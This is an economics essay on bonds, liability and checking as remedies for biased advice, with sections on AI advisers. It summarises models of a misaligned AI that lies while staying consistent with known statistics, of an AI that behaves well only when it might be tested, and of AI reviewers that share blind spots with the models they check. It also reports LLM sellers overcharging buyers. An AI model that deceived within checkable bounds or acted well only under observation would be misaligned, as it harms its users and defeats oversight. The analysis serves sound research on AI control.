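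Transparency also improves disclosure if the seller cannot commit to a rule in advance, because it lets the buyer judge the seller's silence correctly. Even then, Onuchic finds that transparency may weaken the seller's reason to gather good evidence.

### What a bond assumes about the adviser

The risk of losing a deposit or a reputation restrains an adviser only if the adviser values what could be lost, expects to be around when the loss would happen, and doesn't stand to gain more elsewhere. A client who doesn't know the adviser's aims may be wrong about any of these conditions.

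An adviser may not value a stake that someone else will replace. If an employer repays 80% of any bond the adviser forfeits, losing a bond of 1 costs the adviser only 0.2, which is too little to deter a bad recommendation that earns the adviser 0.3. Similarly, a reputation is worth little to an adviser who can start again under a new name.

Advisers who expect to leave cause different problems depending on whether the bond is a promise or a deposit. Suppose an adviser promises to pay 0.6 after a failure but thinks there is less than an even chance of still being around to pay. A bad recommendation then costs the adviser less than 0.3 on average, so the adviser makes it. A deposit paid in advance prevents this, but an adviser who doesn't expect to collect the refund treats the deposit as burned money. With less than an even chance of collecting, the version A adviser would lose on average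 by recommending even a good project, so would stay silent.

The client is least likely to know about larger gains the adviser could make outside the contract. She can see the commission in a contract, but not a bribe, a position in the market or a wish to see her fail. The bond in the opening example would have to exceed 50, and she would ask for that much only if she suspected that the rare project existed. (Many advisers could not afford such a bond, as the next section discusses.) If the adviser wants to harm her, the adviser gains more from bad advice when she loses more, so a bond that is large enough for small decisions may be too small for large ones.

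### An AI adviser that may be friend or foe

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) uses no bond and instead limits how much harm a hostile adviser can do. The client decides which patients to treat. She gains 1 by treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 by treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for each patient she leaves untreated. She knows from past data what share of each group of patients needs treatment. She chooses which further attributes of the patients to show an AI system. The system reports how those attributes relate to the need for treatment, and she acts on the report.

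The AI knows the true relationship. An aligned AI reports it, while a misaligned one tries to do as much harm as possible. The misaligned AI can lie about which patients need treatment, but its report must match the shares the client already knows, or she would detect the lie. The used-car seller who must keep to a known pass rate faces a similar constraint. Fudenberg and Liang compare the best case, in which the AI is aligned and the attributes are as useful as they could be, with the worst case, in which the AI is misaligned and the attributes let it do the most harm.

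In their example, 40% of patients need treatment, and the client shows the AI an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and she gains 0.4 per patient. At worst, the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. This also implies that 40% of all patients need treatment, so she believes it, treats the whole larger group and loses 0.6 per patient.

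She can reduce the danger by choosing an attribute that separates a smaller group, say 19% of patients. The AI can then mislead her only about that group. It cannot persuade her to treat the other 81%, because at least half of them would have to need treatment. That would be at least 40.5% of all patients, and she knows that only 40% need it.

| Share of patients in the smaller group | Best case | Worst case |
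|---|---|---|
| No attribute shown | 0 | 0 |
| 19% | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.60 |

Suppose a client takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Among these options, she should show the 40% attribute if she gives the best case a weight above about two-thirds, the 19% attribute if the weight is between one half and two-thirds, and nothing if it is lower. Fudenberg and Liang call such an intermediate choice a hedge point. When fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, the AI has less room to lie, and each increase in the best case lowers the worst case by the same amount.

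The general advice is therefore to show the AI attributes that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment, and to leave the other patients in one group. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates only 1% of them, the AI can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly. To get this limit, the client gives up most of what an aligned AI could have told her. Fudenberg and Liang assume that she can find attributes that divide patients in any proportions she likes, and that the misaligned AI wants the exact opposite of what she wants. An AI that merely earned a commission would usually do less harm than in this worst case.

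A client can also test the adviser. Fudenberg and Liang describe work by Chen and colleagues (2024), who propose giving an AI tasks without revealing whether they are real. If the AI remembers earlier tasks imperfectly and the client can run enough tests, she can do as well as if she knew its aims, because a misaligned AI either behaves well to avoid detection or eventually misbehaves in a test. The same method could help with the rare project worth 50. Suppose the client stages imitations of it, and the adviser forfeits the bond of 10 for recommending one. The adviser gains a net 40 from recommending a real project and loses 10 from recommending an imitation, so more than four imitations for each real project would deter the adviser. This works only if the adviser cannot tell the imitations from real projects.

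### How language models advise when their interests differ

Hasani Balyani and colleagues assigned language models a bias, and the models mostly announced the state plus that bias, as described in the first section. The researchers first tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then added four reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They tested each model on 200 states between 0 and 1 at each of five levels of bias, under several versions of the instructions. They compared the messages with the most informative equilibrium of the Crawford–Sobel model, measuring information on a scale from 0, where the client learns nothing from a message, to 1, where the client learns which of 20 equal ranges contains the state.

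| Bias | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

As the theory predicts, the messages became less informative as the bias grew, but they conveyed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the sum of the state and the bias. These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

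Once told the number of intervals, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, and the other models did so in at most 0.5%. Hasani Balyani and colleagues nearly missed this result because the original program treated interval numbers and boundaries as points on one scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact boundaries of the seven intervals in 80% of its messages, but the program recorded only two intervals. They corrected the program and also checked the stated intervals directly against the theory.

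The benchmark tests candour in single messages, so no model could gain by being honest now and saving a lie for a more valuable occasion. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would behave like the patient adviser waiting for the 50. The payoffs also existed only as text in the instructions, and telling the models to maximise them had so little effect that the models may not have valued them at all. If so, a bond described in the same way would give them no reason to be accurate.

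## Imperfect checking and the limits on the size of a bond

The earlier bond calculations assumed that someone checks every outcome without error and that the adviser can afford whatever bond the client wants. In practice, whoever checks will miss some failures and penalise some advisers whose projects succeeded.

Let d be the detection rate, the chance that the adviser forfeits the bond after a recommended project fails. Let e be the false-forfeit rate, the chance that the adviser forfeits it after a project succeeds. An adviser with confidence p then expects the bond to cost

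B × [(1 − p)d + pe]

The adviser recommends a project if the commission c is at least this large. As long as d is greater than e, that means

p ≥ (Bd − c) / (B(d − e))

With perfect checking, d is 1 and e is 0, which gives the earlier cutoff of 1 − c/B. The client in version B wants a cutoff of 0.5. A project at that cutoff fails half the time, so the adviser forfeits the bond with probability (d + e)/2. The expected forfeit equals the commission when

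B = 2c/(d + e)

Suppose the checker misses 40% of failures but never penalises a success. The right bond rises from 0.6 to 1, which fully makes up for the missed failures because the adviser then expects to lose as much on every project as with perfect checking.

A larger bond can't make up for false forfeits. If the checker also penalises 20% of successes, the right bond falls from 1 to 0.75, because false forfeits also discourage the adviser from recommending the project at the cutoff. But the adviser now expects to lose 0.45 on a project that is certain to fail and 0.15 on one that is certain to succeed. This difference of 0.3 is half what it was, so the adviser has a weaker reason to tell good projects from bad ones.

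### How errors grow

This matters when the client is wrong about what the adviser earns. Suppose the project's promoter secretly pays the adviser an extra 0.06 for each project the client accepts. The client sets the bond for a commission of 0.3 and follows the adviser's recommendations because she expects a cutoff of 0.5.

| Detection rate | False-forfeit rate | Bond the client sets | Cutoff with the secret payment | Client's average gain |
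|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.667 | None (the adviser recommends everything) | −0.2 |

Without the secret payment, she would gain 0.1125 in every row. The payment lowers the cutoff by

(0.06 / 2c) × (d + e)/(d − e)

The first part is 0.1, and the second is 1 with perfect checking, 2 in the middle row and 9 in the last row. The second part grows without limit as d approaches e. Errors in the other direction grow in the same way. If the adviser earned 0.06 less than the client thought, the cutoff would be 0.6 with perfect checking and 0.7 in the middle row, and in the last row the adviser would recommend nothing.

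Poor checking also lowers the adviser's earnings. With the right bond and no secret payment, the adviser earns an average of 0.034 with perfect checking, 0.017 in the middle row and 0.004 in the last row, where six in ten forfeits follow a project that succeeded. An adviser who had to spend anything to investigate projects would probably give up the work.

False forfeits also mean that a bond can be too large. When checking was perfect, the version A adviser, who knows the state, could post any bond above 0.3 at no cost. With d = 0.6 and e = 0.2, a bond below 0.5 fails to deter bad recommendations, and one above 1.5 deters good ones too. With d = 0.5 and e = 0.4, the bond must lie between 0.6 and 0.75. As e approaches d, this range narrows toward a single sum, just as burned money had to match the commission exactly. In the previous section, advisers posted a bond of 10 while earning 0.3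 on an ordinary project. A false-forfeit rate of just over 3% would make them stay silent about good ordinary projects.

One remedy is to require two checkers to agree that the advice failed before the adviser forfeits anything. If each has d = 0.6 and e = 0.2 and they make mistakes independently, both report a failure in 36% of failures and 4% of successes. The secret payment then lowers the cutoff to 0.375 instead of 0.3. But the right bond doubles from 0.75 to 1.5, because the two checkers together miss more failures. The remedy therefore requires a richer adviser, and it does nothing if the second checker always makes the same mistakes as the first.

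### Courts that judge honesty

A judge who requires less proof can usually catch more bad advice, but will also penalise more good advice. *Biased Financial Advisers, Regulation, and Transparency* (Ganuza, Gomez and Penalva, 2022) studies this choice for a court. In its model, an adviser knows which of two risky investments suits the client, but may earn more by recommending the other. A suitable investment can still lose money. Every client who loses money sues, at no cost, and the court tries to establish whether the adviser was honest. The evidence tends to look better for honest advisers, but never proves it either way. If the evidence falls below a standard set in advance, the adviser must repay the client's loss.

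The bond in version B depends only on how the project turned out, but this court judges what the adviser did, so an honest adviser whose project fails may pay nothing. However, the court cannot increase the damages to make up for the cases it misses. It can only make its standard stricter, which raises both kinds of penalty.

In an illustration by Ganuza and colleagues, a suitable investment loses money 75% of the time and an unsuitable one always does. Suppose dishonesty would earn the adviser an extra 23% of the client's loss. By their formulas, the court can deter it with a standard under which, among advisers whose clients lose money, 26% of the dishonest and 4% of the honest would have to pay. Deterring dishonesty that earns the adviser more requires a stricter standard. At the strictest useful standard, 79% of the dishonest and 37% of the honest would pay, which is enough to deter dishonesty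 that earns the adviser up to 52% of the client's loss. An even stricter standard would weaken the adviser's reason to be honest, because it would add too many penalties for honest advice.

If advisers gain more than this from dishonesty, no standard makes them honest. For such cases, Ganuza and colleagues suggest rules such as a ban on selling some complex products to unsophisticated investors. They give the example of Spanish savings banks that sold their depositors "preferentes", a kind of perpetual debt that the bank repays only if it chooses. Two banks that taxpayers later rescued had issued nearly €8 billion of it to about 400,000 investors, over 78% of whom brought legal claims.

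The adviser may also be able to affect how well the court judges. Clear information helps clients reject unsuitable products, which makes dishonesty less profitable and lets the court be more lenient. An adviser who gains a lot from bad advice may therefore prefer to be unclear, especially if that also leads the court to make more mistakes.

### What the adviser can pay

Suppose the checker in version B catches only a quarter of failures and never penalises a success. The right bond is then 2.4. If the adviser owns only 1, a promise to pay 2.4 is worth no more than a promise to pay 1. The adviser then expects to lose at most 0.25 on any project, which is less than the commission, and so recommends every project.

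An adviser in this position is judgment-proof, meaning that a court could order a payment but nobody could collect it. When someone's assets are smaller than the harm they cause, those assets limit their liability, whatever the court awards. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, credits this general point to Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) and an earlier article by Summers (1983).

If the client controls the commission, she can respond by lowering it. The required bond is proportional to the commission, so an adviser who owns 1 and earns 0.125 would have the right cutoff even if the checker caught only a quarter of failures. Cutting the commission therefore makes a limited bond large enough, though it achieved nothing with cheap talk.

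Insurance can weaken even a bond that the adviser could afford, just as an employer does by repaying forfeits. If an insurer repays half of every forfeit, the client has to ask for a bond of 1.2 instead of 0.6 even when checking is perfect, and if the insurer repays everything, no bond works. Paying for the policy doesn't restore the incentive if the premium is the same whatever the adviser recommends. Raising the premium after each forfeit or leaving the adviser to pay part of the loss would help.

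Abramowicz and Ayres proposed that the adviser sell the forfeit in advance. This avoids this problem because the buyer pays the adviser whether or not the project fails, while an insurer pays only after a failure.

Insurance can make the advice worse, but it also makes the client's compensation more certain if the adviser owes her a warranty payment. A small firm with a large policy can compensate her for losses that it could never cover itself.

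### What a court will enforce

An adviser's wealth doesn't help if a court refuses to enforce the promise to pay. In many countries, courts strike down or reduce a contractual payment that goes too far beyond the loss it is meant to cover. Bauer compares four countries and gives a rough ceiling for each as a multiple of the client's loss.

| Country | How courts treat a large payment | Bauer's ceiling |
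|---|---|---|
| United States | The sum must be reasonable in relation to the loss | About 1 |
| Austria | Courts reduce excessive penalties, on the prevailing view even between businesses | 1.5 |
| England | The sum must not be out of all proportion to a legitimate interest | 3 |
| Germany | Courts can reduce penalties, but not those that merchants agree to in the course of business | 10 |

The English figure is the middle of a range from 1.2 to 4. The UK Supreme Court replaced the older test in 2015, and Bauer says that no single number has been defensible since. The English rule also covers only payments triggered by a breach of contract, so a payment drafted as part of the price may fall outside it. The German figure applies to negotiated contracts. For standard terms, the ceiling is near 1, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice has invalidated a penalty clause in a standard construction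 contract because it allowed penalties of more than 5% of the contract price.

In version B, a failed project costs the client 1, so a court that applied the American ceiling would enforce a payment of up to about 1. If the checker never penalises success, the right bond is 0.6 divided by the detection rate, which stays within the ceiling as long as the checker catches at least 60% of failures. If it catches fewer, the client needs a larger bond than the court would enforce.

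### Checkers with the same blind spots

Bauer combines these ceilings with the problem of proving that advice failed. Like Vaccari's model of job applications, *Three Ceilings* starts from the fact that AI makes impressive documents easy to produce, so a polished legal memo is no longer evidence that its author is competent. A lawyer or auditor can still promise to pay if the work fails, and Bauer asks when such a promise can fully compensate the client.

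Suppose a failure costs the client v, and she can prove it with probability d. To cover her loss on average, the promised payment must be at least v/d. The professional can credibly promise at most M times v, where M is the smaller of the multiple of v that a court will enforce and the professional's available funds divided by v. Full compensation on average is therefore possible only if 1/d is no greater than M.

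The detection rate depends on who does the checking. If the professional relied on an AI model and the reviewer uses a similar one, both may make the same mistake. The reviewer will then approve the work in exactly the cases where it is wrong. Let s be the share of failures that come from mistakes common to such models, and let h be the chance that the reviewer has the same blind spot in those cases. If an independent reviewer would prove a failure with probability d₀, then

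d = d₀(1 − sh)

and full compensation is possible only if

sh ≤ 1 − 1/(Md₀)

For example, if d₀ = 0.85 and the ceiling is twice the loss, the right-hand side is 1 − 1/1.7, or 0.412. Suppose the reviewer has the same blind spot half the time. If 60% of failures come from common mistakes, the detection rate is 0.595, and a payment of 1.68 times the loss compensates the client. If all failures do, the detection rate falls to 0.425, and she would need 2.35 times the loss, which is above the ceiling.

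| Ceiling, as a multiple of the loss | Lowest detection rate that allows full compensation | Largest sh allowed when d₀ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.76 |

Bauer expects s to rise as AI improves, because models' individual mistakes disappear faster than their shared ones. Failures would then be rarer but harder to prove. The evidence comes from studies of language models. Kim and colleagues (2025) found on one set of tests that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third by chance. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score.

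Better records and forensic tools raise d₀ but leave s and h unchanged. Even a reviewer with d₀ = 1 would prove only half of failures if s were 1 and h were 0.5. Bauer therefore proposes a rule that the reviewer's model must not share a provider, training data or underlying weights with the model that did the work. It is uncertain how much this would help, because Kuai and colleagues (2026) found hidden dependence between models from different families. The problem is much smaller when the check is mechanical, such as comparing accounts with an independent ledger.

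Shared blind spots can also make the bond in version B too small. A client who expected the checker to catch 85% of failures, and to penalise no successes, would set the bond at 0.71. If the checker actually caught 50% of failures, the adviser's cutoff would be 0.15 instead of 0.5, and the client would lose 0.04 on average by following the advice.

The size of the job determines whether the courts or the firm's ability to pay limits the bond. In one of Bauer's examples, a law firm with 3 million of insurance handles a matter worth 25,000. It can pay many times the client's loss, so only the courts limit its promise. Another firm has 20 million of insurance for a matter worth 10 million, so it can promise at most twice the loss. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to attach standard clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI. If such a clause applied, the second firm would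 have only its own capital, which Bauer assumes is 15% of its insured amount, and could pay only 0.3 times the loss.

Across six kinds of work in the four countries, *Three Ceilings* finds that money rather than law sets the limit in 3 of the 24 combinations when insurance pays, and in 11 when it doesn't. With h = 0.4, full compensation is possible in 12 combinations with insurance and 4 without. These results assume that insurers attach the exclusions to every policy. If the 15% were 25%, full compensation without insurance would be possible in 10 combinations instead of 4.

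The condition concerns compensation, and deterring bad advice can require much less. With d = 0.85 in version B, fully compensating the client would take a payment of 1.18, but a bond of 0.71 is enough to give the adviser the right cutoff. A court that enforced payments only up to 1 would rule out full compensation but allow the bond. A promise that fails Bauer's test may therefore still produce honest advice. The paper states explicitly that its minimum payment is based on compensation rather than deterrence. It also has no equivalent of a false forfeit, so it leaves out the errors that weaken a bond most.

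*Three Ceilings* is a working paper by the founder and managing director of a firm that sells compliance advice, who is also preparing a book for practitioners on the subject. Its numbers are calibrated, not estimated from contracts or claims, and several are assumed. The paper is more convincing about how the limits interact than about how many real promises would fail.

### Liability imposed on financial advisers

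The law can also make advisers liable whether or not they offer a bond or warranty. Every adviser the law covers must accept this liability, so clients cannot use it to judge which of them is better, but it can still change what they recommend. The field evidence comes mainly from fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest, in the American market for annuities, which are contracts people buy to provide income in retirement.

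Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, whose value depends on how their underlying investments perform. Insurers typically pay brokers higher commissions for selling more expensive annuities. The researchers estimated that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. In 2016, the US Department of Labor proposed holding brokers to a fiduciary standard. After the proposal, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%, and sales became more sensitive to expenses.

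That is a large response to a change in legal duty. But it's unclear how much of it came from individual brokers fearing a penalty, because insurers and brokerage firms could also have changed which products they offered.

Fiduciary duty could improve advice by raising the cost of giving bad advice, as a bond does, or by raising the fixed cost of being an adviser and so changing who enters the market. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used a model of entry and advice to separate these effects and found that both matter in practice. When they simulated stricter versions of the duty, the quality of advice improved with each increase in strictness.

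This result is compatible with version B, where too large a bond harms the client, because the two results measure different things. In version B, the larger bond also made a higher share of recommendations succeed, but the adviser stopped mentioning some good projects. Better advice for the people who receive it is therefore not enough to show that a stricter duty benefits clients as a whole.

Less biased advice can also affect prices. Alcalde and Vial (2020), in *Intermediary Commissions in a Regulated Market with Heterogeneous Customers*, examined records of Chilean retirees from 2004 to 2012. They chose between an annuity and gradual withdrawals from their savings, and could use an independent adviser or an insurer's sales agent. Advisers and agents initially earned 2.5% of the retiree's fund for an annuity and nothing for withdrawals. In November 2008, the regulator cut the annuity commission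 to 2%. In April 2009, it let independent advisers, but not sales agents, earn 1.2% on withdrawals.

Clients of independent advisers bought fewer annuities after each change. Clients of sales agents bought fewer only after the first, the only change that affected the agents' pay. This pattern would be expected if commissions had been influencing the advice. However, the changes reduced the stake directly and did not add liability.

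In the model that Alcalde and Vial built to explain the data, intermediaries care about both their commissions and whether a product suits the client. A stricter fiduciary duty would make them care more about suitability, so more clients would trust their advice. Clients who follow advice pay less attention to prices, which lets firms charge more and hurts every buyer, especially those who use no intermediary. In many of their simulations, a regulator trying to reduce bias would do better to raise the lower commission than to cut the higher one, because raising the lower one avoids the rise in prices.

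## Advice that cannot be checked

A bond stops working when the false-forfeit rate equals the detection rate. Suppose whoever judges the version A adviser cannot tell good projects from bad ones and calls 30% of each a failure. A bond of 1 then costs the adviser 0.3 on average whenever the client acts, which equals the commission. The adviser recommends every project if the bond is smaller and none if it is larger. Burning the same amount would have the same effect.

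### How a bond turns into a fee

The general argument has three premises. The enforcer here is whoever decides whether the adviser forfeits the bond.

1. The penalty can depend only on what the enforcer observes, which is the adviser's message, the client's action and any evidence that appears later.
2. Given the message and the action, the enforcer is as likely to see any particular evidence after bad advice as after good advice.
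3. A given penalty hurts the adviser equally whether the advice was good or bad.

Let F(m, a, o) be the penalty for message m, action a and evidence o. The adviser then expects to pay

Σ P(o | m, a) × F(m, a, o)

where the sum covers everything the enforcer might see. The state does not appear in this formula, so a bad recommendation costs the adviser exactly as much as a good one. The bond has become a fee for recommending. A larger bond or a more elaborate contract changes the size of the fee, but advisers with good and bad projects still pay the same. An adviser who dislikes risk behaves no differently, because the whole range of possible penalties is the same in both cases, and not only the average.

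Like burned money, such a fee conveys information only if advisers gain more from being believed in some states of the world than in others. An adviser on a flat commission gains the same amount from being believed whatever the state. If the fee goes to the client, it compensates her for acting, but she still learns nothing from it about the project.

The argument leaves out what the client knows but cannot prove to the enforcer. She may be sure that a consultant's plan hurt her business and still be unable to convince a court. She can't collect the bond then, but she can stop hiring the consultant, and his fear of losing her as a client may deter bad advice that a bond could not.

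The adviser's beliefs about the evidence also matter. A bond deters an adviser who wrongly thinks the enforcer can recognise bad advice, just as a dummy camera deters some thieves. In theory, a bond can also work when the enforcer penalises failures only slightly more often than successes. If it penalises 2% of failures and 1% of successes, any bond between 15 and 30 separates good projects from bad ones in version A. But even the smallest of these bonds is fifty times the commission, so few advisers could afford it.

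The same argument applies to penalties based on the number of recommendations. A penalty for recommending more than 40 of every 100 version A projects still depends only on the adviser's messages, so an adviser on a flat commission has no financial reason to pick the right 40.

### Late outcomes, warnings, vague claims and hidden failures

Some advice takes decades to prove right or wrong. If an adviser discounts the future at 5% a year, a promise to pay 1 in thirty years costs them only 0.23 today, less than the version A commission. A deposit is a stronger deterrent because the adviser hands over the money now, but an honest adviser then has to wait to get it back.

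Suppose the deposit earns 5% a year and the adviser discounts the future at 8%. Getting the deposit back after thirty years is then worth 43% of the original sum to the adviser. Recommending a bad project costs the whole deposit and recommending a good one costs 57% of it, so the bond must be between 0.3 and 0.53. With a wait of a hundred years, it must be between 0.3 and 0.32, and it is almost a fee for recommending any project. A longer wait also makes it harder to separate the effect of the advice from other causes of success and failure. The client could instead return the bond at an early sign of success, but the adviser would then care about that sign rather than the final result.

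A warning is hard to check because the client often never learns what a rejected project would have earned. Suppose that 60% of projects are good, so the client would go ahead without advice and gain 0.2 on average. Her adviser has a stake in a rival and earns 0.3 whenever she stays out, so the adviser warns her about every project. A bond on the warnings would only be a fee for giving them, because it could not depend on whether they were correct.

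She can still see what happens to the projects she accepts, and so can offer the adviser slightly more than 0.3 for each success. The adviser then gains by recommending good projects and warning her about bad ones. She makes 0.6 on average from the projects and pays the adviser about 0.18, which leaves her with 0.42. A contract can therefore improve advice that nobody can check if it rewards the alternative message, whose results are visible. (Some warnings are easy to check. Anyone can look up the later price of a share that an adviser said not to buy.)

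No outcome can prove a vague claim wrong. An adviser who says that a project "could do well over time" can attach a bond of 10 without risk, because the enforcer will always return it, so the client learns nothing from its size. She can ask the adviser to name a result and a date. An adviser who knows that the project is good loses nothing by naming them, so the client has reason to suspect one who refuses. An adviser who isn't sure may have a better excuse for being vague.

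Finally, the adviser may be able to hide a failure from the enforcer. Suppose this costs the version B adviser 0.4 and always works. With a bond of 0.6, the adviser hides every failure, so it expects to lose 0.4 instead of 0.6 from each one. The cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the client's average gain from 0.1125 to 0.034. A larger bond would change nothing, while a bond just below 0.4 would lead to almost the same advice and leave failures visible to future clients. If hiding a failure costs less than 0.375, no bond makes the advice worth following.

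### Services the buyer cannot judge

Car repairs and medical treatment are partly checkable. The owner can tell whether the car runs, but not whether it needed the new gearbox. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" in 1973 for services of this kind. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish three ways a seller can cheat:

- undertreatment, where the repair is too small to solve the problem
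- overtreatment, where the repair is larger than the problem requires
- overcharging, where the seller bills for a larger repair than he carried out

They also distinguish two protections for the buyer. Under liability, the seller must solve the buyer's problem, which prevents undertreatment but not overtreatment or overcharging. Under verifiability, the buyer can see what the seller supplied, though not whether she needed it. This prevents only overcharging.

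A bond that the mechanic forfeits if the car breaks down again works like liability. It deters repairs that are too small, because the customer can see the car break down again. It doesn't deter overtreatment and only adds a fee, because the car runs after a needless large repair just as it would after a necessary one.

*Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which buyers never learned whether a seller had exaggerated a mild problem. Sellers who applied a basic solution to a severe problem paid a large penalty. About 60% of sellers who saw a mild problem called it severe, which let them charge more. Only about 5% of sellers never lied. Buyers accepted roughly 80% of the high-price offers and still gained on average.

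The sellers' diagnoses could also be wrong. In the paper's numerical illustration, a third of problems are severe and sellers mistake a fifth of mild ones for severe, so only 71% of the problems they honestly diagnose as severe actually are. Even a buyer who later discovered that her treatment was unnecessary could not conclude that the seller had lied.

When advice cannot be checked, only conscience makes lying worse for the seller than telling the truth. Beck and colleagues (2013), as cited by Vranceanu and colleagues, found that sellers who had promised fair treatment were less likely to deceive. An unenforceable promise may therefore reduce deception, but only among sellers who mind breaking it.

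Overtreatment is easier to detect in statistics than in a single case. Dulleck and colleagues describe a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The gap suggests that surgeons perform some operations on patients who know too little to refuse them, although doctors' families may also differ in health or attitudes. No patient could use the gap to claim a bond, because it does not show which operations were unnecessary.

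### Liability and verifiability in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues ran the first large experiment on these markets, with 936 students. Buyers had a large or a small problem with equal probability, and solving either was worth 10 points. The small repair cost the seller 2 points and the large one cost 6. Sellers posted a price for each repair, and buyers then decided whether to trade without knowing which one they needed. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points. Groups of four buyers and four sellers played for 16 rounds. The 16 treatments varied whether the market had liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and a way for buyers to recognise sellers they had met before.

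If everyone cares only about money, the theory makes clear predictions for the treatments without competition or recognition:

- With neither rule, sellers always do the small repair and charge for the large one. Buyers then get a solution half the time, so they will pay at most 3. That leaves the seller a profit of 1, which is less than 1.6, so nobody trades.
- With liability, buyers always get a solution and will pay 8. Sellers do the right repair at an average cost of 4 and always charge 8.
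- With verifiability, sellers charge 6 for the small repair and 10 for the large one. They make 4 on either, so they have no reason to do the wrong one, and buyers trust them.

Liability and verifiability should therefore work equally well. In the experiment, only liability did.

| Average over all rounds | Neither rule | Liability | Verifiability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
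| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Large problems that got the small repair | 53% | – | 60% | – |
| Small problems that got the large repair | 6% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Overcharging when sellers had the chance | 88% | 75% | – | – |
| Buyer's average points | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |

Without liability, buyers would have done better not to trade. Verifiability failed because sellers posted the wrong prices. Only about 4% of offers under verifiability alone had the equal profit margins the theory requires. The most common prices were 6 for a small repair and 8 for a large one, which split the gains equally between the buyer and an honest seller. But at those prices the seller earned 4 on a small repair and only 2 on a large one, and so had a reason to undertreat.

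Even with neither rule, 27% of sellers did the right repair in all 16 rounds. Buyers learned from bad experiences. Without liability, they traded 57% of the time after a repair that worked and 32% of the time after one that didn't.

Liability hardly reduced overcharging, which buyers still could not check. Sellers overcharged three times in four, down from 88%, and the drop could have been due to chance. Unlike undertreatment, which left problems unsolved, overcharging mainly moved money from buyers to sellers.

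Competition and recognition were poor substitutes for liability. When the market had both but neither rule, 85% of buyers traded, but the market achieved only 14% of the possible gains because sellers undertreated 64% of large problems. Under liability, competition shifted most of the gains to buyers, whose average gain rose from 2.12 to 4.56.

These figures show what perfect liability can achieve, since the software prevented sellers under liability from doing too small a repair. Real sellers can dispute whether a repair failed or who caused the failure. Liability may also leave some problems unsolved if buyers don't know how much repairs cost a particular seller. In a theoretical model by Li, Ouyang and Zhang (2023), adding verifiability to liability leads to some overtreatment but improves welfare overall, because sellers solve more of the large problems.

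*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports a similar ranking from a version of the experiment with American participants recruited online. The participants, about 300 in each role, made decisions for a single round under each rule. About 65% of buyers chose to trade when neither rule applied or under verifiability, and about 80% did so under liability. The market earned 61% of the maximum possible income with neither rule, 65% with verifiability and 84% with liability. These percentages include the income of buyers who stayed out, so their levels are not comparable with the earlier ones. The sellers were much more honest than the students in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment. Only 15% to 20% of their decisions involved overcharging, and about 30% of sellers planned to cheat at least one buyer.

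Erlei also let people buy from a language model that the researchers had told to maximise the seller's income. With neither rule, 44% to 50% of buyers traded with the model, compared with 66% for human sellers. Under liability, the two rates did not differ. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used GPT-5.1 for both buyers and sellers. Liability brought every buyer into the market, but sellers with no instructions to care about buyers still overcharged. In repeated markets without liability, nearly all buyers eventually traded because prices fell, although these sellers almost always planned to undertreat them. The buyers responded to the prices and ignored the incentives those prices gave the seller.

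Two other remedies avoid the need to check each repair. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's (2020) research review discusses separating diagnosis from treatment. A mechanic who only diagnoses earns nothing from a larger repair, so he has no commission for a bond to offset. Online ratings may also help. Erlei cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) in which ratings improved outcomes for buyers, but being able to diagnose their own problem did not. However, ratings measure buyers' satisfaction, and a buyer may be satisfied with a repair she didn't need.

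### Checking one adviser against another

A client who cannot check the truth may be able to check whether two advisers agree. In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021) model two advisers who want the same thing. Each publicly chooses how to investigate, privately sees the result and reports to the client. If both choose the same investigation, they see the same result, so conflicting reports prove that one of them lied. The client doesn't know which one, and responds with a decision that leaves a liar no better off whatever the true result was.

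In version A, she can stay out if the reports conflict. Suppose both advisers earn 0.3 when she acts and both know the state. If the project is bad and one adviser falsely recommends it, the other's honest report leads her to stay out, so the lie gains nothing. If the project is good, a false warning costs both advisers the commission. Honest reports are therefore an equilibrium in which she gains 0.4, without a bond or anyone learning how the project turned out.

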